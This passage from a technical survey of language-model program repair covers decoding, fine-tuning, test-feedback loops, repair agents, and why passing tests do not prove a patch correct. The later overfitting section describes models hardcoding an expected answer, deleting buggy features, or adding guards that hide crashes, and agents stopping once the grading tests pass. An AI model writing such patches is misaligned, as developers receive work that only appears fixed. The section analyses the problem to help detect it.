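- After `lo`, `<` has 0.55, `<=` 0.35, `!=` 0.06 and `>` 0.04.
- After `<`, `<=` or `!=`, `hi` has 0.95.
- After `lo < hi`, the final colon has 0.6 and a plus sign 0.3. After `lo <= hi`, the colon has 0.98.

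Greedy decoding picks `<` and reproduces the bug. Beam search keeps several partial patches at each step, choosing those with the highest product of token probabilities. The number it keeps, called the beam width, is 2 here.

| Step | Most probable partial patches | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lo` 0.90, `hi` 0.08 | both |
| 2 | `lo <` 0.50, `lo <=` 0.32, `lo !=` 0.05 | first two |
| 3 | `lo < hi` 0.47, `lo <= hi` 0.30 | both |
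| 4 | `lo <= hi:` 0.29, `lo < hi:` 0.28, `lo < hi +` 0.14 | first two |

The correct condition finishes first, although its operator was the less probable choice at step 2. The search also discards `lo < hi +`, the start of another correct condition, `lo < hi + 1`. A beam width of 3 would have kept it. Wider beams find more patches but take more computation. RewardRepair uses a width of 200, and AlphaRepair uses 25 for each pattern of blanks when it is given the faulty line.

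Beam search gives the same list every time, and the patches in it are often very similar. Sampling draws each token at random instead. The temperature T changes a token's probability p_i to

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The operator in the example would then have these probabilities:

| Temperature | `<` | `<=` | `!=` | `>` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
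| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

At very low temperatures, nearly every sample repeats the bug. At a temperature of 2, a quarter of the samples contain an operator that cannot repair the loop. A high temperature is more likely to spoil a long patch, because each token is another chance to sample an unsuitable one.

Xia and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, in their case 95%. In the example at a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the first three operators add up to 0.96, so nucleus sampling removes `>`.

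### Ranking and filtering candidates

Running a large test suite on every candidate can take hours, so many tools test the most probable patches first. They usually rank patches by negative log-likelihood, summed or averaged over the tokens.

The choice between the sum and the average affects how longer patches rank. With the invented probabilities, `lo <= hi:` has a sum of 1.23 and an average of 0.31. If the last two tokens of `lo < hi + 1:` have probabilities 0.9 and 0.95, its sum is 2.12 and its average is 0.35. The sum puts the longer condition at a much greater disadvantage than the average does, although the two conditions are equally correct. Still, Xia and colleagues found that ranking by the sum worked slightly better on Defects4J, perhaps because real fixes tend to be short. With either ranking, correct patches came up sooner than in a random order.

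Likelihood is better at separating patches that pass the tests from those that fail than at identifying the correct patches among those that pass. When OpenAI's Codex model filled gaps in Defects4J programs, the average negative log-likelihood per token (lower means more likely) was 0.43 for both correct patches and plausible ones, meaning those that pass the tests, and 0.50 for patches that failed. The differences were larger when it wrote single lines, with averages of 0.19 for correct patches, 0.28 for plausible ones and 0.57 for failing ones.

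AlphaRepair fills blanks from left to right. When it chooses the first token, the later ones are still blank, so the scores it gives early tokens are unreliable. It therefore scores each completed patch again, hiding one token at a time and recording the probability of that token given all the others. The patch's final score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. Rescoring raised the correct patch's average rank from 612th to 418th.

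Before testing, a tool can discard candidates that repeat the original code, have invalid syntax or do not compile, which takes little computation. This is especially useful for lower-ranked candidates. The share of RewardRepair's patches that compiled fell from 45.3% in the top 30 to 33.1% in the top 200.

### Nine models compared in 2022

Xia and colleagues compared several of these forms of generation on the same benchmarks. They tested nine models ranging from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, drew 200 samples per bug and checked the plausible patches by hand. The models are now obsolete, but few studies have compared the forms so directly. The table gives the results on Defects4J 1.2 for Codex, the strongest model.

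| What Codex had to write | Bugs attempted | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole function | 255 | 102 | 63 |
| The faulty hunk, given the code before and after | 154 | 77 | 62 |
| One line, given the code before and after | 80 | 47 | 39 |
| One line, given only the code before | 80 | 37 | 32 |

Codex correctly fixed 40% of the bugs when it filled a gap and 25% when it rewrote the function. The 255 functions it rewrote include bugs with changes in several places, so the difference between the rates doesn't reflect the form alone. Rewriting also led to more overfitting patches. Of the bugs with a plausible patch, 62% had a correct one when Codex rewrote the function, compared with 81% when it filled a gap.

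The last two rows cover the same 80 bugs, so comparing them shows how much the code after the fault helps. That code matters in the binary search because the line `hi = mid - 1`, which makes `<=` the right operator, comes after the loop condition. Models that received only the earlier code also made many syntax errors, such as opening a block that the later code did not close.

With results from the three settings combined, Codex fixed 99 of the 255 bugs, compared with 67 for AlphaRepair, the best earlier tool. All nine models together fixed 109.

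Larger models fixed more bugs but were much slower. Among five models trained on the same data, the number of correct whole-function repairs rose from 6 for the smallest to 18 for the largest, while speed fell from 139 patches a minute to about 2. Size was not the only factor. Codex had 12 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion for the largest model, but it had much more training on code and fixed 63 bugs.

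Among later models, too, the larger ones did not always repair more bugs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 600,000 patches from four open models. CodeLlama-7B, which specialises in code, outperformed the general-purpose LLaMA-2-13B on every benchmark. DeepSeek-Coder had almost five times as many parameters as CodeLlama but repaired four fewer bugs on Defects4J 1.2. CodeLlama also fixed nine bugs that none of the other three models fixed, so using a small model alongside a larger one can increase the number of bugs repaired.

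### Fine-tuning on bug fixes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the developer's fix for each training bug more probable. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of ten code models in which fine-tuning raised repair rates up to tenfold. Fine-tuning also required a lot of computation, and the models often relied too heavily on the suspected fault location.

Adapters reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small number of added parameters. RepairLLaMA, for example, adds parameters equal to 0.06% of a 7-billion-parameter model and trains them on a single graphics processor. It fixed 144 Defects4J bugs. The mix of fixes in the training data also affects what a fine-tuned model can repair, as a later section explains.

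Fine-tuning trains a model to match one particular fix, so it can favour a wrong patch that resembles that fix over a correct patch written differently. Ye and colleagues give the example of a Java formula that contains `-dim / 2`. Both numbers are integers, so Java drops any fraction from the result. The developer replaced the expression with `-0.5 * dim`. A model might instead write `-dim / 2d`, where `2d` is the decimal number 2, which is equally correct. It might also write `-d * dim`, which does not compile because `d` does not exist. The usual training loss was higher for the correct alternative (0.42) than for the broken one (0.12), which differs from the developer's fix by a single token.

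### Rewards from compilers and tests

RewardRepair was an early attempt to solve this by running patches during training. After ordinary fine-tuning, it gives each generated patch a reward R:

| Result | R |
|---|---|
| Identical to the faulty code | −0.4 |
| Does not compile | −0.2 |
| Compiles but fails the developers' tests | 0.2 |
| Passes the developers' tests | 0.4 |
| Also passes tests generated from the developer's fixed program | 0.6 |

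It then multiplies the usual loss by 1 − R. In the Java example, the broken patch's loss would rise from 0.12 to 0.14, and the correct alternative's would fall from 0.42 to 0.17. This removes most of the difference, but the broken patch would still have the lower loss.

Across four benchmarks with 901 bugs, this extra training raised the number of correct fixes only from 193 to 207. The method requires programs that can be compiled and tested, and Ye and colleagues had such programs for 123 bugs, compared with about 3.5 million bug-fix pairs for ordinary training.

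Newer systems train on many more executable programs and use reinforcement learning. The model writes patches, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write patches like those with high scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B this way in *BoostAPR*. They first fine-tuned it on explanations and patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only the roughly 35% of patches that passed all tests.

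Next, they sampled four patches per training bug from the fine-tuned model, ran them, and used the results to train two scoring models. One predicts the quality of a whole patch. Its training scores combine whether the patch applies, the share of tests it passes and a penalty for large edits. The other estimates which edited lines helped or hurt the patch, partly by checking whether those lines appear in the error's stack trace. In the final stage, both models' scores guided the repair model, with further penalties for malformed diffs.

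Fine-tuning raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with one patch from 17.8% to 23.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 38.3% with the whole-patch score alone and to 40.7% with line scores added. Two other reinforcement learning methods reached 36.1% and 37.5% with the same model and data, so most of the gain does not depend on this design.

The success rates do not show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning about bugs, and some of it may have come from better formatting. Li and colleagues counted every malformed diff as a failure, and in tests by Glukhov and colleagues, about half of this base model's diffs did not apply, even though the model was given the finished code. The whole-patch scorer also received only the diff, without the bug report or surrounding code, so it could not directly check whether a patch suited its bug. It still produced better results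 than scorers that received more context.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, identifies sparse pass/fail feedback as the main difficulty in training repair models with tests. If none of a model's patches pass, a pass/fail reward gives it nothing to learn from. *ExecCritic* (2026) extends this training to writing tests, rewarding a model for tests that capture the reported problem and distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

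### How success grows with the number of candidates

Drawing more samples helps most with bugs that the model fixes occasionally. If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct, 20 independent samples include a correct one 64% of the time, and 60 samples do 95% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, 60 samples include a correct one only 6% of the time. A benchmark contains both kinds of bug, so the first few dozen samples usually bring the largest gains.

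Xia and colleagues increased the number of samples per bug from 200 to 2,000 for InCoder, an infilling model with 6.7 billion parameters. The model then correctly fixed 25 of 78 single-line Defects4J bugs, up from 21, and 32 of the 40 Python programs in QuixBugs, up from 27. Adding templates that keep part of the faulty line, as AlphaRepair does, raised these totals to 39 and 37, so on the Defects4J bugs the templates helped more than the tenfold increase in samples.

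Sun and colleagues found that 96% of the correct patches the model StarCoder generated for one set of small student Java programs appeared among its first 30 samples. Bugs in large projects may well need more samples.

*Co-PatcheR*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), uses many samples to compensate for small models. One of its three 14-billion-parameter models finds the fault and writes patches, and the other two write tests that reproduce the reported problem. All three learned from worked examples written by larger models, without reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues kept only examples that reached the right answer, and also trained the patch writer to criticise patches.

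For each issue, Co-PatcheR generates 60 candidate patches and four tests. It runs the candidates against these tests and the project's own, then breaks ties by choosing the most common patch. Co-PatcheR solved 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41% for an earlier specialised model with 70 billion parameters. A system built on the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 60.6%.

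Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 60 raised Co-PatcheR's success rate only from 43.2% to 46%. Unlike pass@k, these figures count only the patch the system submits. Extra candidates cannot lower pass@k, but they can give the system more wrong patches to choose from, and Tang and colleagues warn that too many can make its final choice less accurate.

How the patch was chosen mattered more than the extra 40 candidates. With the same 60 patches and the same test results, settling ties by majority vote solved 46% of the tasks, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose solved 45%, and using a separate scoring model solved 36.4%.

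## Repair with test feedback and tool-using agents

When a model draws 60 candidate patches from the same prompt, the last one benefits from nothing the tests revealed about the first 59. The model may even propose the same wrong patch many times. Feedback-based repair adds each failed candidate, with a report of how it failed, to the next prompt. If I is the first prompt, p₁ the first patch and f₁ the report on it, the model draws its nth patch from

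P(pₙ | I, p₁, f₁, …, pₙ₋₁, fₙ₋₁)

instead of from P(p | I). The chance of success can therefore change between attempts. It rises if the reports point to the cause, and falls if the earlier patches lead the model to keep adjusting a bad idea.

### Returning test failures to the model

Xia and Zhang (2023) presented ChatRepair, an early example of repair with test feedback, in *Keep the Conversation Going*. Its first prompt contains the faulty function with a gap at the fault, the original line, and an example fix from the same project. It also includes the failing test's name, the line of the test that failed, and the error message.

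The error message sometimes contains part of the fix. In one Defects4J bug, the fix replaces the string `"\\0"` with `"\\000"`. Nothing in the faulty function suggests three zeros, but the error message shows them in the expected output.

ChatRepair then works as follows:

1. The model proposes a patch, and ChatRepair compiles it and runs the tests.
2. If the patch fails, ChatRepair adds it to the prompt with a report. When the original test still fails, the report is one short sentence, because the prompt already has the details. For a compiler error or a different failing test, it includes the new message.
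3. After three failed patches, ChatRepair clears the conversation and starts again from the first prompt.
4. Once a patch passes every test, ChatRepair shows the model the passing patches found so far and asks for a different one. It continues until it has used its budget of 100 or 200 queries.

In one repair, the model's first patch referred to a class the compiler could not find. The second used an existing class and compiled, but still failed the original test. The third called a method named `isNoType()` and passed. Asking the model for alternatives as a last step gives developers several plausible patches to choose from, in case the first one is wrong.

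With GPT-3.5 and the exact location of each fault, ChatRepair correctly fixed 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs at $0.42 each. The same model fixed 105 without test information or feedback on failed patches. Because this comparison removes both at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the first error message and how much from learning from failed patches.

### Collecting runtime values before patching

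An error message shows where a failure surfaced, which may be some distance from its cause. *DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a charting library. A function restricts a number to an allowed range, but then mistakenly uses the original number to calculate a shade of grey. The program crashes with a message about an invalid colour.

Given that message, a model is likely to add a limit to `g`. The patch passes the tests but leaves the wrong variable in place. Printing the values at run time makes the mistake much clearer. The original number is −0.5, `v` is 0.0 and `g` is −127. Since `v` is valid and `g` is not, the calculation of `g` must be at fault.

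DebugRepair collects such values in three steps. It first trims the failing test, which may check many things unrelated to the bug. It works backwards from the statement that failed and keeps only the statements that set or change something the failure depends on. It repeats this pass whenever it finds another object, because two variable names may refer to the same object.

Next, the model chooses important variables and adds print statements to the faulty function. DebugRepair checks that the function is otherwise unchanged and still compiles. If the model's edits fail this check ten times, a fixed set of rules adds print statements at assignments, conditions, loops and returns. In the binary search from the first section, the output for the failing search would show `lo` and `hi` both reaching 2 and the condition `lo < hi` becoming false, which points directly to the bug.

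In the third step, the model writes patches. Its first attempt in each session uses only the error message. If that fails, the model sees the printed values and gets up to three more attempts, with a report after each failure. If those fail too, DebugRepair discards the conversation and collects new values in a new session, up to a total of six sessions. Once it finds a plausible patch, it asks the model for up to eight alternatives, so it tries at most 32 candidates per bug.

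Wu and colleagues compared DebugRepair with 15 earlier tools. With GPT-3.5, it correctly fixed 224 Defects4J bugs, while ChatRepair fixed 162. These totals exaggerate the difference, because ChatRepair attempted only the single-line bugs among those added in version 2.0 of the benchmark. On those single-line bugs, DebugRepair fixed 50 and ChatRepair 48. On version 1.2, DebugRepair fixed 111 bugs and ChatRepair 114. But DebugRepair needed far fewer candidate patches than ChatRepair, which tried up to 500 per bug.

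Six of the tools were also rerun with the same newer model, DeepSeek-V3. DebugRepair fixed the most bugs, 295. ReinFix, which searches for fix ingredients and similar past fixes, came second with 236, and the model alone fixed 155.

DebugRepair also helps stronger models. GPT-5.5 correctly fixed 269 of 483 single-function bugs with a basic prompt and 359 with DebugRepair. With DebugRepair, it produced plausible patches for 474 bugs, but about a quarter of those bugs had no correct patch.

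DebugRepair also fixed both the Java and Python versions of every QuixBugs program, and 153 of 163 Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs. On 73 recent bugs from real projects, it fixed 35, while ChatRepair fixed 17.

The next table shows what happened on Defects4J when the researchers removed parts of the system, using GPT-3.5.

| Version of DebugRepair | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|
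| Complete | 283 | 224 |
| Failing test not trimmed | 215 | 164 |
| No print statements | 213 | 165 |
| Stops at the first plausible patch | 283 | 173 |
| Print statements from rules only | 233 | 189 |
| Print statements from the model only | 227 | 181 |

Trimming the test mattered as much as the print statements, which is surprising because trimming shortened the printed output by only 18.6%. No version removed both, so the table does not show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

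All these results come from systems that were given the faulty lines. When Wu and colleagues supplied only the function and the line that Ochiai ranked most suspicious, correct fixes fell from 224 to 164 with GPT-3.5 and from 295 to 225 with DeepSeek-V3.

### Runtime evidence on request

DebugRepair selects which values to record before the model starts diagnosing the bug. *PRACREPAIR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model look up values during diagnosis. The tool records every statement the faulty function executes and the values of its variables. The model can then make up to ten queries, for example to find a variable's value at the start of a branch. If a patch fails, the tool also shows how the new run differs from the original.

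This comparison helped with a bug in a file compression library, where a function wrote out each byte after seven bits instead of eight. The model's first patch corrected the condition inside the loop, but a different error appeared. The two runs showed that the code after the loop no longer matched the new condition, and the second patch changed both the condition and that code. PracRepair correctly fixed 275 Defects4J bugs with GPT-3.5 and 333 with GPT-4o.

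Another approach checks the program's values against conditions that should hold partway through. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) describe it in *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals*. The model proposes points in the program and a condition for each. Because it may propose wrong or useless conditions, the tool calculates two shares for each one:

α = passing tests that satisfy the condition / passing tests that reach it

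β = failing tests that satisfy the condition / failing tests that reach it

It keeps conditions that usually hold when the program works and often do not hold when it fails (a high α and a low β).

This filter can discard a correct condition. In a correct binary search, `lo` is greater than `hi` whenever the loop ends without finding the value. The buggy version ends its search for 4 with both variables at 0, which violates this condition, but it still happens to return the right answer. The search for 5 does not count because it returns before the loop ends. α is therefore 0, and the tool would reject the condition even though it describes the bug exactly.

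### RepairAgent, an early agent

The systems above follow a script that their designers wrote, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. For example, an agent can read another file when an error message mentions an unfamiliar function.

Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024) built RepairAgent, which they describe as the first autonomous repair agent based on a language model. It has 14 tools for tasks such as reading code, searching the project, finding similar function calls and testing a patch. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and names one tool. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. The agent can take up to 40 steps by default.

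In early trials, the model often explored the code aimlessly. Bouzenia and colleagues therefore divided the work into three stages: understanding the bug, collecting information for a fix, and trying fixes. Each stage allows only certain tools, but the agent can return to an earlier stage if its explanation of the bug proves wrong. When it tests a patch, the system also prompts the model for up to 30 variants, because a failed patch may be nearly right.

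One repair shows the advantage of searching. The faulty code passed the wrong constant to a function, and the correct one, `Branch.ON_EX`, did not appear nearby. The agent searched for similar calls, found the constant in another file and used it in the fix.

The researchers removed parts of the agent and tested each version on the same 100 Defects4J bugs. The full agent correctly fixed 21. It fixed 14 without the stages, 11 without the search tools and 6 when the prompt kept new information for only one step. That last version repeated its searches and used wrong file names.

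RepairAgent, using GPT-3.5 and perfect localisation, correctly fixed 164 of all 835 bugs. ChatRepair fixed 162, although it attempted fewer than half as many. On version 1.2 of the benchmark, RepairAgent fixed 74 bugs and ChatRepair fixed 114. Bouzenia and colleagues observed that RepairAgent sometimes proposed complicated changes for bugs that needed simple ones. It fixed 49 bugs that required changes to several lines, compared with ChatRepair's 29, but ChatRepair never attempted many of those bugs.

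RepairAgent rarely got larger fixes right in newer projects. In a sample of 100 bugs from GitBug-Java, it correctly fixed 9 of the 19 single-line bugs and 4 of the other 81.

### How an agent resolves a repository issue

ChatRepair and DebugRepair need a failing test to start. A user who reports a problem on GitHub usually gives only a description, so an agent has to create the test itself. Current agents do this with a few general tools: a shell, a file viewer, a text search and an editing command.

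Suppose a user reports that `find`, the binary search from the first section, cannot find the last item in a list. A typical run would go like this:

1. Reproduce the problem. The agent writes a short script that searches [3, 5, 8] for 8, runs it and sees -1 instead of 2.
2. Search the project. The agent looks for the definition of `find`, reads that file and checks which other code calls the function.
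3. Edit the code. The agent replaces `while lo < hi:` with `while lo <= hi:`, quoting more of the surrounding code if that line occurs twice in the file.
4. Test the change. The agent reruns its script and the project's own tests. It may also try other inputs, such as an empty list.
5. Submit. The agent ends the run, and the system extracts the difference between the old and new files as the patch.

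The agent can change this order. If the script in step 1 fails because a library is missing, it can install the library first. If a test fails in step 4, it can go back to searching.

Other systems run their stages in a fixed order and let the model repeat its work within each one. *ExpeRepair* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write tests and another to write patches. The test agent revises its script until the script reproduces the issue. The system then prompts the model to identify suspicious files and the faulty lines in each. Finally, the patch agent writes several candidates per round until one passes the script or the rounds run out.

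Mu and colleagues found that these scripts often cover only the symptom in the report. Their system, ExpeRepair, therefore has the patch agent revise its passing patch for edge cases and the test agent write more tests. The model then chooses among the candidates using all the test results. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ExpeRepair solved 74.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 60.3% in SWE-bench Lite.

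### What feedback costs

A fixed procedure limits the number of model calls in advance and can keep each prompt short. An agent's prompt grows as it reads more code. The table below gives the figures that Wu and colleagues collected for three systems using GPT-3.5 on Defects4J.

| System | Patches per bug | Tokens per bug | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRepair | 500 | 210,000 | $0.42 (later $0.14) |
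| RepairAgent | 117 | 270,000 | $0.14 |
| DebugRepair | 32 | 38,000 | $0.036 |

ChatRepair's cost fell to a third because the model became cheaper. The cost comparison between systems is rough, since they attempted different sets of bugs and the prices come from different dates.

Agents spend much of their budget on bugs they never fix. RepairAgent used about 21,000 tokens on a bug it fixed and 315,000 on one it did not. It cost 14 cents per bug across 835 bugs, or about 71 cents per correct fix. Running tools, mainly the tests, took 99% of its time.

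Choosing the context more carefully can reduce costs further. *CausalRepair*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), shows the model only the statements that ran during the failing test and affected its result. With DeepSeek-V3, it correctly fixed 313 Defects4J bugs at $0.029 per successful fix.

### Searching with a population of candidates

A system that keeps revising one patch may never reconsider the idea behind it. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (Le, Van and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that searches a rotated sorted list, such as [4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2]. The program compares the ends with the middle to find which half is in order. This fails for a list with repeated values such as [1, 0, 1, 1, 1], where both ends and the middle are 1.

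The correct fix is to drop one element from each end and check again. Repair systems tended to adjust the comparisons instead, because the program already passed most tests and seemed nearly right.

EvolRepair, Le and colleagues' tool, keeps several candidates at once, as GenProg did, and groups them by the tests they pass. The similarity of two candidates is the number of tests that both pass divided by the number that at least one passes. If one candidate passes tests 1 to 4 and another passes tests 1, 2, 5 and 6, their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. A combination of the two might pass all six tests.

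In each of up to five rounds, the model reads groups of candidates and writes a new program that combines their strengths. Some groups contain similar candidates and others are mixed. The model also revises three individual candidates using their error reports, and the tool keeps the candidates that pass the most tests. GenProg combined candidates by exchanging statements without regard to their meaning, whereas the model can rewrite the code so that the parts fit together.

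The researchers tested this on 326 faulty Python programs that Claude models had written for 120 programming problems. They gave about the same number of attempts to ChatRepair and REx, a method that chooses which earlier candidate to revise next. Each table entry gives the share of programs that passed every test in a single run, followed by the average cost per program.

| Model | ChatRepair | REx | EvolRepair |
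|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.4%, $0.034 | 38.3%, $0.030 | 43.3%, $0.033 |
| Kimi K2 | 85.9%, $0.023 | 90.3%, $0.018 | 92.9%, $0.023 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93.3%, $0.006 | 94.5%, $0.010 | 96.6%, $0.011 |

EvolRepair did best with all three models, but its lead over REx shrank from 4.9 percentage points with the weakest model to about 2 with the strongest. Revising individual candidates contributed more than combining them. With DeepSeek V3.1, the success rate fell to 88.1% without revision and to 94.5% without combination.

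These results come from short programs with thorough tests. Le and colleagues did not compare EvolRepair with agents, and testing dozens of candidate patches would take much longer in a project whose tests take an hour to run.

### Memory of past repairs

Most repair systems start each bug with no record of earlier ones. *MemRepair*, by Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026), adds such a record to an agent that fixes security flaws. Its memory has three parts:

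- 14,063 past security fixes from public projects
- the agent's own successful repairs, each with a short explanation of why it worked
- the agent's failed patches, each with the change that later made it work

The agent first looks for entries from the same project and language with the same type of security flaw, as classified by the standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). If it finds fewer than two entries, it also searches other projects. It consults the failed patches only after one of its own patches has failed, and it stops after three failures.

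MemRepair fixed 58.0% of the flaws in SEC-Bench, a set of 200 memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs. OpenHands, a general coding agent, fixed 38.5% and is the fairest comparison because it used the same model and test command. With its memory switched off, MemRepair fixed only 36.0%, so the memory accounts for its advantage. The failed patches were the most useful part of the memory. With them alone, MemRepair fixed 50.5%, compared with 48.0% with only its explained successes and 42.0% with only the public fixes.

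On PatchEval, a second security benchmark, MemRepair fixed 74.7% of 75 JavaScript flaws, 53.0% of 85 Go flaws and 46.2% of 65 Python flaws. Each language has its own set of flaws, so the differences may come from the difficulty of the flaws rather than the languages.

The following table compares MemRepair with other agents on these benchmarks and on the C++ part of Multi-SWE-bench, which contains ordinary repository issues.

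| Benchmark | Agent | Model | Resolved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench | MemRepair | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0% | $0.26 |
| SEC-Bench | OpenHands with test command | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.5% | $0.18 |
| SEC-Bench | SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.5% | $1.29 |
| PatchEval | MemRepair | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.2% | $0.25 |
| PatchEval | SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8% | $2.39 |
| PatchEval | OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | $4.64 |
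| Multi-SWE-bench, C++ | MemRepair | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | $0.32 |
| Multi-SWE-bench, C++ | InfCode-C++ | GPT-5 | 25.6% | not given |

Much of the variation in scores comes from the models. On Multi-SWE-bench, MemRepair's score fell from 30.6% to 15.1% when it used the older DeepSeek-V3. InfCode-C++, an agent built for C++, scored 13.2% with that model, so the advantage from MemRepair's memory was under two points.

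MemRepair also has an advantage that an agent in ordinary use would lack. Before submitting a patch, the agent can run the benchmark's own grading tests, including the attack that the patch must stop. SWE-bench withholds its grading tests. MemRepair's memory also accumulates solutions to earlier tasks in the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues exclude the flaw being repaired, but they apply a date limit only to fixes from the same project, so the agent may see later fixes from other projects.

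### Where feedback and agents fail

Test feedback helps little if the model has misunderstood the bug. RepairAgent called its patch-testing tool an average of 17 times for bugs it did not fix and 6 times for bugs it did. Only about 7% of the calls for unfixed bugs produced a plausible patch. The program that runs the agent warns it when it repeats an identical command, but the program cannot detect a new command based on the same mistake. ChatRepair and DebugRepair reduce this problem by clearing the conversation after a few failures, although this also discards any useful information from those attempts.

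The kind of feedback also matters. When Liu and colleagues switched off MemRepair's memory, the agent's only feedback from the patch checker was whether to look elsewhere or revise the patch in the same place. That version did slightly worse than OpenHands, which had no such instructions.

Agents often edit the wrong files, or only some of the right ones. OpenHands failed on 123 SEC-Bench tasks. In 62 of these, its patch missed at least one file that the developers had changed. In the other 61, it edited all the right files but still failed. For example, in a multimedia program, it corrected the calculation of a buffer's size but not the later step that copied data into the buffer.

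A patch can succeed without changing all the files that the developers changed. Of MemRepair's 116 successful patches on SEC-Bench, 30 left at least one file from the developers' fix unchanged. In one case, the developers stopped an invalid value where it originated, while the agent blocked it just before the program would have crashed. Both patches stopped the known attack.

Stopping at the first passing patch is also risky. The version of DebugRepair that stopped there produced correct fixes for 51 fewer bugs, although it found plausible patches for just as many. Asking for alternatives recovered those fixes, but the study counted a bug as fixed if any of the alternatives was correct, so a developer would still have to recognise the right one.

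An agent that can run the grading tests may also stop too early. Developers fixed memory leaks in two files of ImageMagick, an image-processing program. The test triggered only the leak in the first file. MemRepair fixed that leak and left the others, and the benchmark counted the repair as a success.

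## Why a patch that passes the tests may still be wrong

Every test suite leaves some inputs unchecked, and a patch that passes the tests but goes wrong on those inputs is called overfitting. Some overfitting patches come from a wrong diagnosis of the bug, and others from a system that keeps changing the code until the failure disappears.

### How wrong patches pass

The crudest overfitting patch copies the expected answer into the code. For the binary search from the first section, a model could add these lines at the top of the function:

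```python
if x == 8:
    return 2
```

All three tests now pass, but the function returns 2 whenever someone searches for 8, whatever the list contains, and it still misses the last item of other lists.

A patch can also remove the feature that contains the bug. Suppose a photo program crashes on damaged location data. Deleting the code that reads locations stops the crash, and the patch passes if no test checks a photo's location.

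A guard that hides the symptom is harder to recognise, because good fixes often add guards too. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler should pass up to 14 arguments to a function separately and pack 15 or more into an array, but a wrong number in one condition made it pass 15 separately. The code that ran next was written to receive an array, so it treated an ordinary value as an array's address and read memory outside the permitted area.

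The developers fixed the bug by correcting a condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read arguments had no such check and could still crash. If the first argument was an array, the program treated it as the whole argument list and produced a wrong result without any error.

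Agents often make changes close to the crash. When Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's agent Codex on 300 security flaws, 81% of its patches changed a function listed in the crash's stack trace. For 92 of the flaws, the developers had made their fix outside those functions, but 64% of the agent's patches for these flaws changed a function in the trace. Such a patch can be correct, but it has a higher risk of stopping the crash without fixing its cause.

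A guard can also block valid input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])` because it wrongly treated the arguments as text. One possible patch raises an error unless both arguments are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should convert the text to a number and return a list. The developers' patch corrects the faulty condition, so this call still works.

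### How much a pass proves

The value of a pass depends on the tests and on how often the system writes correct patches. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and a the share of wrong candidates that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct patch, then

share of plausible patches that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × a).

Here is the result for 10,000 candidates when the tests accept 2% of wrong patches.

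| Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Wrong ones that pass | Share of passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 9,500 | 190 | 500/690 = 72% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 9,950 | 199 | 50/249 = 20% |

The tests are equally strict in both rows. The second bug is harder, so a smaller share of the passing patches is correct, and a pass is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct. To bring that share back to 72%, the tests would have to accept only 0.2% of wrong patches.

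Generating more candidates does not solve this problem. With 60 independent candidates for the harder bug, the chance of at least one correct patch is 26%, and the chance of at least one wrong patch that passes the tests is 70%. Real candidates are not independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake, but a tool that stops at the first passing patch is still more likely to accept a wrong one when the bug is hard.

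Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* compares agents on 63 security flaws from a competition for automated repair systems. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of them, and about 62% of its patches were correct. The best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45, and a larger share of their patches, about 80%, were correct.

The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure varies with the system. An agent that can run the tests and revise its patch until they pass will produce more incorrect patches that pass than a model that writes its patches without seeing the tests.

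### Tests that reject correct patches

The formula also assumes that a correct patch always passes, but tests can check for details missing from the bug report. For example, the report may state only that empty input should raise an error. If the developers' test accepts only one type of error, a patch that raises another suitable type will fail.

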